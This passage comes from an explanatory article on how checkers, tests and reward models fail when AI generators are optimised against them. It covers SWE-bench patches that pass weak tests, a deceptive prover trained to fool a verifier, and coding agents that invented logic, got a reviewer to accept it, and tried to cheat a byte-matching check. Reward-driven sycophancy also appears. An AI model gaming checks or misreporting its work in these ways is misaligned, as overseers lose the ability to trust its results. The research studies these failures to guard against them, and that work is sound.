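People therefore still have to read the final statement, the definitions it depends on and the list of axioms, though this is far less than 43.1 million lines. *AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code* (Han, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a separate team had checked four major theorems leading to the classification. The team listed faithfulness to the original text among its main technical difficulties. It supplemented the kernel's check with independent reviews, and its system stops and asks a person when something is doubtful.

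### Valid outputs without variety

A generator can pass a perfect checker every time without producing much variety, like the one that wrote only repetitions of `()`. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example from LaTeX, a typesetting system whose compiler rejects formulas with mismatched braces. A generator that looks only at the last few characters can satisfy the compiler by never nesting braces, although real mathematics is full of nested formulas.

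Learning from a perfect checker can also be slow. Suppose a designer must choose one of a million generators. Each writes a safe output half the time and its own special output the other half, and the checker accepts the safe output but only one of the million special ones. Finding the right generator takes about half a million queries on average. A designer who can build a new generator could instead make one that always writes the safe output. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, more generally, a learner restricted to a given family of generators may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They also show that a learner that can go outside the family needs far fewer queries to write almost only valid outputs and cover the real data nearly as well as the best generator in the family that writes only valid outputs.

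### Checking by asking questions

In an interactive proof, the judge asks questions that depend on coin tosses, so the generator can't prepare its answers. Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two balls, and the generator claims that they have different colours. The judge hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the colours differ, the generator can always answer correctly. If they are the same, it can only guess, and has less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 right answers, the judge can therefore be almost certain that the colours differ, even though it can't see the difference. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a judge with limited time can use such questioning to check any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if doing so would take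 the computer an enormous amount of time.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied a looser version of the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions to school maths problems. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards in an honest role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a deceptive role for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier became harder to fool over several rounds. People with limited time also got better at checking the honest solutions, but worse at spotting errors in the deceptive ones. The honest prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer.

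In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day compared several ways for a verifier to question one or more provers, and tested them on a graph problem and on checking code. A trained verifier has learned to resist the tricks that came up in training, but unlike Lean's kernel, it isn't guaranteed to reject every wrong answer.

### What tests can show

Most programs come without proofs, so developers run them on a few inputs and check the results. If a program is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, it passes n randomly chosen tests with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 37 per cent for 100 tests and 0.7 per cent for 500.

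The calculation assumes that nobody chose the program because it passed those tests. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 programs, each wrong on a different random 1 per cent of inputs. The chance that at least one passes all 500 tests is 99.9 per cent. Bringing that chance below 1 per cent would take 1,146 tests.

A generator trained against fixed tests can learn to pass them without solving the general problem, because training adjusts it according to the test results. In the extreme case, a program could store the tested inputs and their correct answers, and return zero for everything else. It would pass every test, however many there were, but be wrong on almost all other inputs. Fresh random tests would expose it at once, as long as their results didn't go back into training. Generated programs are usually much better than this, partly because the base model learned from code that people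 wrote to work on inputs in general.

Real tests also aren't random. Developers tend to write them to confirm a particular fix, so whole kinds of input may be missing.

### Patches that pass and are wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real Python projects. Each gives a coding agent a description of a bug or a requested change, and the agent writes a patch. The patch counts as correct if it passes the test files that the developers changed when they resolved the problem.

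Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined the passing patches of three coding tools. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8 per cent of the patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to compare each patch with the developers' own fix, and 29.6 per cent of the patches behaved differently. A difference isn't always a mistake, because a problem description may leave details open. The researchers checked 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6 per cent certainly wrong. From this they estimated that 11 per cent of all passing patches were wrong and that these had raised the tools' scores by about 6 percentage points.

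In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate in a larger group. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on the benchmark, then strengthened the tests. A language model first wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. It then made subtly wrong versions of the developers' fix that still passed, and wrote new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8 per cent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, which moved it from first place to fifth.

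In one problem from the web framework Django, the patch had to hand a password to another program through a function that accepts only text. The developers' fix converted the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, even though they would fail if the password were stored as a number.

The 19.8 per cent figure is open to some dispute. In the Django case, the task as Yu and colleagues summarise it doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so a developer might accept some of the rejected patches. The researchers did look for new tests that required incidental details of the developers' fix, and loosened those tests. The two studies also covered different agents, so the difference between 11 and 19.8 per cent doesn't show that the problem grew.

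Tests can be too strict as well as too weak. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of its 731 tasks were broken. Some had tests that rejected working code because it differed from the developers' version in ways not specified in the task description. For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests let incomplete work pass. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put the figure at 4.1 per cent. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

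A patch that works on every input may still not be fit to merge. Maintainers also want readable code that follows the project's conventions, and tests rarely check for either.

### More attempts against the same tests

If a generator can make many attempts, tests can pick out the good ones, but only up to a point. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the case in which a system draws N programs and submits a random one of those that pass. Let p be the chance that a program is right, τ the chance that a right program passes, and f the chance that a wrong one does. The share of all programs that pass is s = τp + f(1 − p), and the chance of submitting a right program is

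(τp/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor is 1 minus the leak rate, and it doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one program passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The table uses p = 0.2, τ = 1 and f = 0.1.

| Programs drawn | At least one is right | The submitted one is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 57.6% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 68.8% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 71.4% |

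The last column cannot exceed 71.4 per cent, regardless of the number of attempts. On a harder problem, where only 1 per cent of programs are right, the limit falls to 9.2 per cent, so about nine in ten of the programs that pass are wrong.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already shown that such a limit exists, and concluded that a weak model can't match a sufficiently strong one merely by trying more often. When wrong programs were penalised, the best number of attempts was often below ten. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found the same problem in maths, where automatic marking gave higher scores than manual marking however many solutions the model generated. False passes were more common on harder questions.

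Iyengar also found, on three sets of programming problems, that wrong programs from stronger models were more likely to pass the tests. A stronger model can still have a lower leak rate. If it raises p from 0.2 to 0.6 and f from 0.1 to 0.2, the leak rate falls from 28.6 to 11.8 per cent, because 8 per cent of all programs are wrong and pass in both cases, but the stronger model writes three times as many right ones.

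### Training on weak tests

Weak tests are also common in the data used to train coding agents. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 17,861 training tasks, all of which had passed the usual check that the tests fail on the original code and pass on the developers' fix. A language model then wrote plausible but wrong patches from the task description and ran them through the scorer used in training. On 5,351 tasks, or 30 per cent, a wrong patch earned the full reward.

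The usual check misses this because it never includes a wrong patch. When Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests and trained a model on the same tasks, it had mastered 29 per cent of them by step 250, compared with 40.9 per cent under the original tests. Yet the model trained with the stronger tests did better on problems outside the training set, so some of the apparent mastery under the weaker tests must have been false.

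In the same project, Liu and colleagues found a flaw in software that runs before the tests. Coding agents issue commands in a strict format, and a program called a parser reads them. Parsers often repair small errors, so a badly formed command can still run, lead to a correct patch and earn a reward. In a run on 160 tasks, the researchers gave no reward if the parsed commands were invalid, but didn't check the model's original text. The share of attempts that earned a reward rose to 74.5 per cent, then began to collapse as formatting problems appeared. When they checked the original text too, training didn't collapse. The parser had repaired the errors before the judge checked the commands, so training could reinforce them.

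### Rebuilding a program from the finished version

Tests are weak because they try only some inputs. Matching decompilation avoids this weakness. A compiler turns readable source code into machine code, and decompilation works backward from the machine code when the source is missing. In matching decompilation, as TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains, the new source code must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original program. If every byte matches, the two programs behave identically on every input, so nobody has to choose tests.

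An AI agent can run this comparison repeatedly without a person checking its work. TechSpot credits it with much of the recent progress in rebuilding old games, although many of these projects also built on five or six years of volunteer work.

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project that began without such a check. In the first month, three AI agents rebuilt parts of a first-person shooter and a fourth reviewed their work. They covered about 80 per cent of the game, and the rebuilt version started, displayed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some logic, left out other parts, and replaced simple memory lookups with far slower ones. When they wrote comments to justify a departure from the original, the reviewer tended to accept the explanation instead of checking the game.

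Heumann concluded that the reviewer lacked an objective definition of "correct", and added an automatic pass/fail comparison with the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* reports that the agents at first tried to cheat this check. After three months, 99 per cent of the game's functions were present and 83 per cent matched the original byte for byte. Those that didn't match aren't necessarily wrong, because different machine code can do the same job.

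A byte comparison ignores whatever the compiler discards, such as comments and many of the names that make code readable. It could also pass a source file that contained the original machine code as raw data, with nothing reconstructed. And it can't judge improvements, because a version with a bug fixed no longer matches. Heumann's team originally wanted security fixes and versions for other systems too, but put these off to concentrate on reproducing the original game.

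## Repairs to the judge and their measured effects

When a test suite misses a kind of mistake, developers can add tests that catch it. Reward models are harder to repair, because they combine everything they respond to into one number. Changing how the score treats one quality can change how the generator handles the others.

### Subtracting a known bias

If a score depends too much on length, the simplest repair is to measure the dependence and subtract it. Lamparth and colleagues describe the standard version as a projection:

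r′(y) = r(y) − g · φ(y)

Here φ(y) is how much longer the answer is than average, and g is the length coefficient in a linear regression that predicts the scores from length and other measured features. The designer estimates g on an audit set, a fixed collection of answers. If each extra 100 words adds 0.4 points there, the projection subtracts 0.4 points for every 100 words above average. Rerunning the regression on the corrected scores gives a length coefficient of exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

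A developer can also skip the regression and penalize length at a fixed rate during training. Lamparth and colleagues did this in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a small Llama model became more confident and less accurate. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps against a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer, and ran each setting with four random seeds. Then they asked the trained models 1,000 trivia questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right.

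| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the stronger penalty, the models were 84 per cent confident on average but right only 41 per cent of the time. Their confidence also became a worse guide to which answers to trust. The chance that a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72 to 65 per cent.

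The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for trivia accuracy under the stronger penalty runs from 29 to 52 per cent, and the changes under the weaker penalty could be due to chance. The stronger penalty, set at 8, also more than cancelled the bias toward longer answers. Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, while this penalty made them 22 tokens shorter than the base model's.

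Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models already tend to give lower scores. That could explain why confidence rose. It's less clear why accuracy fell, since answers to trivia questions are short anyway. They didn't count refusals, but they think refusals are unlikely to be the reason.

They also had reason to suspect that shorter answers might be more sycophantic. They studied 14,375 replies by eight models to people who had asked Reddit whether they were in the wrong and had been judged at fault by other users. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. In the training experiment, however, the penalty didn't significantly change how often models abandoned an answer when a user challenged it.

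### Why an audit set can't show whether a repair worked

Removing one bias from the reward can change other qualities of the answers. For example, suppose answers vary in length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations from the average, and the base model's answers follow a normal distribution. The reward is the sum of all three, but the designer wants only accuracy. By the tilt formula with β = 1, rewarding length shifts average confidence by the base model's correlation between length and confidence, and average accuracy by its correlation between length and accuracy. Removing length from the reward undoes both shifts.

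The table applies this correction to four base models.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | More accurate but also more confident |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

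The reward model, the correction and the audit set can be identical in all four cases, so any score computed on the audit set is identical too. Lamparth and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that no such score can distinguish the four outcomes, even if the designer knows the true quality of every answer in the audit set. Reward-model benchmarks that test accuracy on fixed answers all have this limit.

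The researchers call the harmful case "bias substitution" because, in their account, optimisation shifts from the corrected bias to another one. The example can be explained without this shift, because the change in confidence comes entirely from the base model's habits, as in the earlier example of rewarding semicolons. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't directly test whether their trained models' rewards had come to depend more on confidence.

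Benchmarks that only check rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. A projection usually changes the spread of the scores, so it can strengthen or weaken optimisation without affecting the result of a ranking test.

The remedy is to optimise one generator against the original reward and another against the corrected one, then compare their true quality and their other biases. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is enough to identify the outcome, which follows almost immediately because they define the outcomes by those same quantities. In practice, it is hard to measure true quality and to know which biases to look for. For example, a comparison that tracks only length, confidence and sycophancy can't rule out a new bias towards bullet points.

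They recommend using at least two base models of different origins, with either best-of-n selection or a short training run. If quality falls, the designer can try subtracting only part of the bias. If some partial correction improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, length was probably providing useful information.

None of the 30 published methods surveyed was shown to remove a bias without causing another problem. For five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Studies of another 12 reported better quality after optimisation but too little about other biases, and studies of the remaining 13 didn't measure quality after optimisation. No study measured the optimised model's confidence.

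### Comparing answers to different prompts

Two of those five failures came from Lamparth and colleagues' new test of published length corrections. For each prompt, a small Llama model generated 64 answers, and each of five reward models selected the answer it scored highest, with and without the correction.

One correction fits a curve of score against length across the answers to all prompts and subtracts it. On general prompts, this cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the correlation's average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116. For Skywork Qwen 0.6B, one of the newer reward models, the same-prompt correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so a weak bias toward long answers became a stronger bias toward short ones. On school maths problems, the correction lowered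 another reward model's accuracy from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent.

This can happen because different prompts call for answers of different lengths. Suppose essay prompts get 500-word answers that score 5 on average, factual questions get 50-word answers that score 3, and length doesn't affect the score among answers to the same prompt. Across all answers, each extra 100 words goes with 0.44 extra points. Subtracting that amount makes the reward model score shorter essays above equally good longer ones.

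The other correction, by Fein and colleagues, compares long and short answers to the same prompt, finds the direction in which they differ inside the reward model, and removes it. This weakened the length correlation for all five models on general prompts. Answers selected with the correction beat those selected without it more than half the time for four models, but only 46.2 per cent of the time for the fifth. Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers, so an independent test would be useful.

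### Reweighting the training data

Designers can also act earlier, by changing how much each preference pair counts during reward model training. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried this in *Patterning in Practice*, using a 9-billion-parameter reward model and 74,508 preference pairs.

The repair was tested on RM-Bench, which pairs a correct answer with a wrong one and varies the style of each. In easy pairs, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one, so a bias towards that style helps the judge. In hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. In normal pairs, the styles match.

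One version of the repair weighted pairs by length alone, giving a pair less weight if people had preferred the longer answer and more if they had preferred the shorter one. The rule was strong enough to give many pairs negative weights, which in this method swaps the preferred and rejected answers. The table shows accuracy in a single training run of each kind.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
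|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Reweighted by length alone | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |
| Reweighted by estimated effect | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |

Reweighting by length raised accuracy by 30 points on hard pairs but lowered it by 41 on easy ones, where the reward model did worse than chance. The correction had mostly reversed the bias, which the hard pairs alone would not have shown. Accuracy also fell on normal pairs, where style gives no clue. Wang and colleagues didn't tune the strength of the correction, so a weaker version might do better.

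The last row shows their main method, which they had previously used on the bracket classifiers. They made many slightly altered copies of the trained reward model, and gave a training pair more weight if the copies that fitted it well also tended to do well on hard test pairs. The calculation deliberately traded accuracy on easy pairs for accuracy on hard ones. Over five runs, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on easy ones. They used RM-Bench both to set the goal and as the main test, so these figures don't show how well the method would work on biases absent from the benchmark.

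The method also made the judge less accurate on RM-Bench's harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response is to answer. Accuracy on easy pairs of this kind fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. The preferred response in these pairs was longer because it answered the question, but the pairs' average weight had dropped to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. Restoring their normal weight raised accuracy to 83.0 per cent and kept the gain on hard pairs.

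Better data can raise accuracy on all three kinds of pair. A Skywork reward model trained with a 40-million-pair collection scored 97.6 per cent on easy pairs, 96.9 on normal ones and 93.5 on hard ones. But good results on style don't rule out other faults. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of a closely related Skywork model, which they used in their own training experiment. The audit found that the model gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words or invented quotations from named officials.

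Some researchers try to suppress biases without specifying which ones. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, compute the score as a sum of non-negative factors, and training favours using only a few of them. They hope this will remove superficial features, and they report less exploitation of the reward. But length predicts people's choices in many datasets, so favouring a few useful factors may not remove length.

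### Enlarging what the judge can compute

None of these corrections helps if the judge can't compute whether an answer is right. A typical reward model processes an answer in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out when each depends on the one before. A longer answer gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with realistic numerical precision, answering in one pass, can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that circuits can solve when the number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer and the number of components grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Each component can check whether at least a certain number of its inputs are on, so the circuits are good at counting.

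Bracket matching is in TC0. One stage of counting can find the nesting depth at every position at once, and another can check that the depth never goes below zero and ends at zero. The limit therefore doesn't explain why some of the two- and three-layer networks in the bracket experiment learned only to count.

A shell game with five cups is harder. Someone puts a ball under one cup and repeatedly swaps pairs of cups, and the task is to say where the ball ends up. The effect of each swap depends on where the ball was before it. Computer scientists believe that no TC0 circuits can solve this for sequences of every length, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, any judge that gives an immediate verdict will have an expressivity gap on long enough sequences, though a large model could still handle short ones.

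Written reasoning avoids this because a language model reads its own earlier words before writing the next one. A judge can write down the ball's position after each swap, so it only has to work out one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that, under certain assumptions about the transformer's design, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, rather than only those in TC0, if the number of written steps grows as a fixed power of the input's length.

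The generator can supply the steps instead, as it did with the depth labels for brackets. If an answer lists the ball's position after every swap, a judge can check all the steps in parallel in a single pass.

A judge that can compute more may still value the wrong things. If it has learned to prefer long answers, it may write a paragraph explaining why the longer one is more thorough. Reasoning judges have nevertheless done well on benchmarks. RM-R1, a family of reward models from 2025 that reason in writing before choosing between two answers, did better on average over three benchmarks than some much larger models that give a score directly. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differed in their training. They also don't show that reasoning judges are better for training a generator, where the advantage often reversed, as mentioned earlier.

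### Combining judges

Averaging several judges reduces errors if the judges make different mistakes. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, give a formula for how much this helps. Suppose each judge scores a right answer and a wrong one, and the difference between the two scores varies from question to question with a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both 1. A single judge then prefers the right answer 84.1 per cent of the time. If m such judges have equal weight and every two of them have a correlation of η, their combined accuracy is

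Φ(√(m / (1 + η(m − 1))))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Correlation between judges | 1 judge | 4 judges | 16 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 97.7% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 89.7% | 91.5% | 92.1% |
| 0.9 | 84.1% | 85.1% | 85.3% | 85.4% |

With a correlation of 0.9, an unlimited number of judges adds little more than one point. A hundred copies of the bracket counter would add nothing, because they would all pass the same wrong strings.

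Optimisation makes shared mistakes matter more than the table suggests. The formula describes ordinary questions, whereas a generator under training moves towards whatever earns a high combined score, including outputs that all the judges overrate. Requiring every judge to approve an output doesn't solve this. Four judges that each pass a tenth of wrong outputs would together pass only one in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent, but would still pass a tenth if they all made the same mistakes.

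In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that combinations of reward models trained on the same preferences were harder to exploit than single reward models. This was especially true when the combined models came from language models pretrained with different random seeds, not just fine-tuned with different ones. But the generator still exploited faults that all the combined models had in common. For example, it learned to write its answers as lists.

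Combining different kinds of judge may give more variety, but the result also depends on how the judges are weighted. In the image experiments in *T2I-R1*, adding a fourth judge to three others lowered the scores for both colours and spatial relations. Wang and colleagues choose the weights, which can be negative, using a few answers whose true quality is known.

A judge whose scores are unrelated to quality can still be useful if it is given a negative weight. Suppose one judge is right 84.1 per cent of the time, as above, and a second measures only length. Length is unrelated to correctness on average but has a correlation of 0.6 with the first judge's scores. The best combination subtracts 0.6 times the second score from the first, which raises accuracy to 89.4 per cent. This is the same method as the projection above, and it has the same weakness, because optimisation can change the correlation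 that the weights depend on.

### Choosing which outputs to check before training

A designer who can get only a few reliable labels could use them to correct the judge before training begins. Designers usually label some of the base model's outputs, but a small sample will probably miss a rare mistake that the judge overrates. Training can then make that mistake common, as in the earlier one-in-a-thousand example. A stronger KL penalty would limit the damage, but it would also limit how much the model improves.

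Dandapanthula and colleagues keep the strength of optimisation the same and change which outputs get labels. Their method, envelope sampling, starts from all the generators that training might produce if the true reward were somewhere near the judge's score. It then samples outputs for labelling in proportion to the highest probability that any of these generators would give them.

Suppose there are three possible outputs, and training might lead to either of two generators. One produces the outputs with probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 per cent, and the other with probabilities of 5, 5 and 90 per cent. The method takes the higher probability for each output (90, 5 and 90) and divides it by their total, 185, so it draws the outputs about 49, 3 and 49 per cent of the time. Neither generator then produces any output more than 1.85 times as often as the method draws it. If the designer had sampled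 from the first generator alone, the second would produce the third output 18 times as often as it was sampled.

This ratio matters because it limits how much an error that looks small in the sample can grow after training. In the notation used here, Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the trained generator falls short of the best possible value of true reward minus KL penalty by at most

C · V / (2β)

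C is the largest such ratio for any generator that training might produce, and V is the variance, over the sampling distribution, of the errors that remain in the corrected judge. No sampling distribution has a smaller C than the envelope does. If no generator produces any output more than C times as often as the sample does, the sum of each output's highest probability under any generator can't exceed C. That sum is 1.85 in the example, so 1.85 is the lowest possible C.

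To draw from the envelope in practice, the researchers first train a generator against the uncorrected judge. They then sample its outputs and discard some, keeping rarer outputs with higher probability. This requires an extra training run to find out what the faulty judge encourages.

### Invented vital signs and agreeable answers

In the first experiment, a small Qwen model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients, and another Qwen model judged how complete the notes were. The judge overrated notes that included plausible vital signs, such as blood pressure readings, that nobody had mentioned. GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model, supplied the reference ratings, which would ideally have come from physicians. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing Terra's ratings of eight notes. The researchers then trained the note writer against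 the corrected judge.

| Generator | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after correction with base-model notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after correction with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The same number of labels gave very different results, and the difference in quality was too large to be chance. Correcting the judge prevented the harm from training, but the generator trained after envelope sampling was barely better than the untrained one. Its notes were more complete by the original judge's standard, though this evidently did little to raise their scores from the reference model.

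In the second experiment, on sycophancy, a model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief. It could give only the right answer or the user's, and initially it was wrong 3.1 per cent of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and optimising against it with β = 0.25 raised the error rate to 37.7 per cent. The error rate was still above 33 per cent after 256 labels on answers drawn from the base model, but was 2.1 per cent with 256 envelope labels.

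Nearly all the base model's answers were right, so most of its labels went to answers the judge didn't overrate. Covering both answers to all 58 questions took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model. That ratio is close to the theory's prediction of one divided by the share of bad outputs in the base model. The repair replaced the judge's score with the true one for each labelled answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge could apply what it learned to new questions.

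The theory also assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's score, which designers usually can't check. If the judge is badly wrong about a kind of output that is rare in the envelope, the labels may not reveal the error.

Labeling outputs taken directly from the generator trained on the faulty judge would be simpler, but Dandapanthula and colleagues find that this isn't enough when the judge overrates several kinds of bad output by different amounts. The most overrated kind can take up most of the sample, leaving few labels for the others. Once the designer has corrected the judge's worst mistake, training can move the generator towards the next one.
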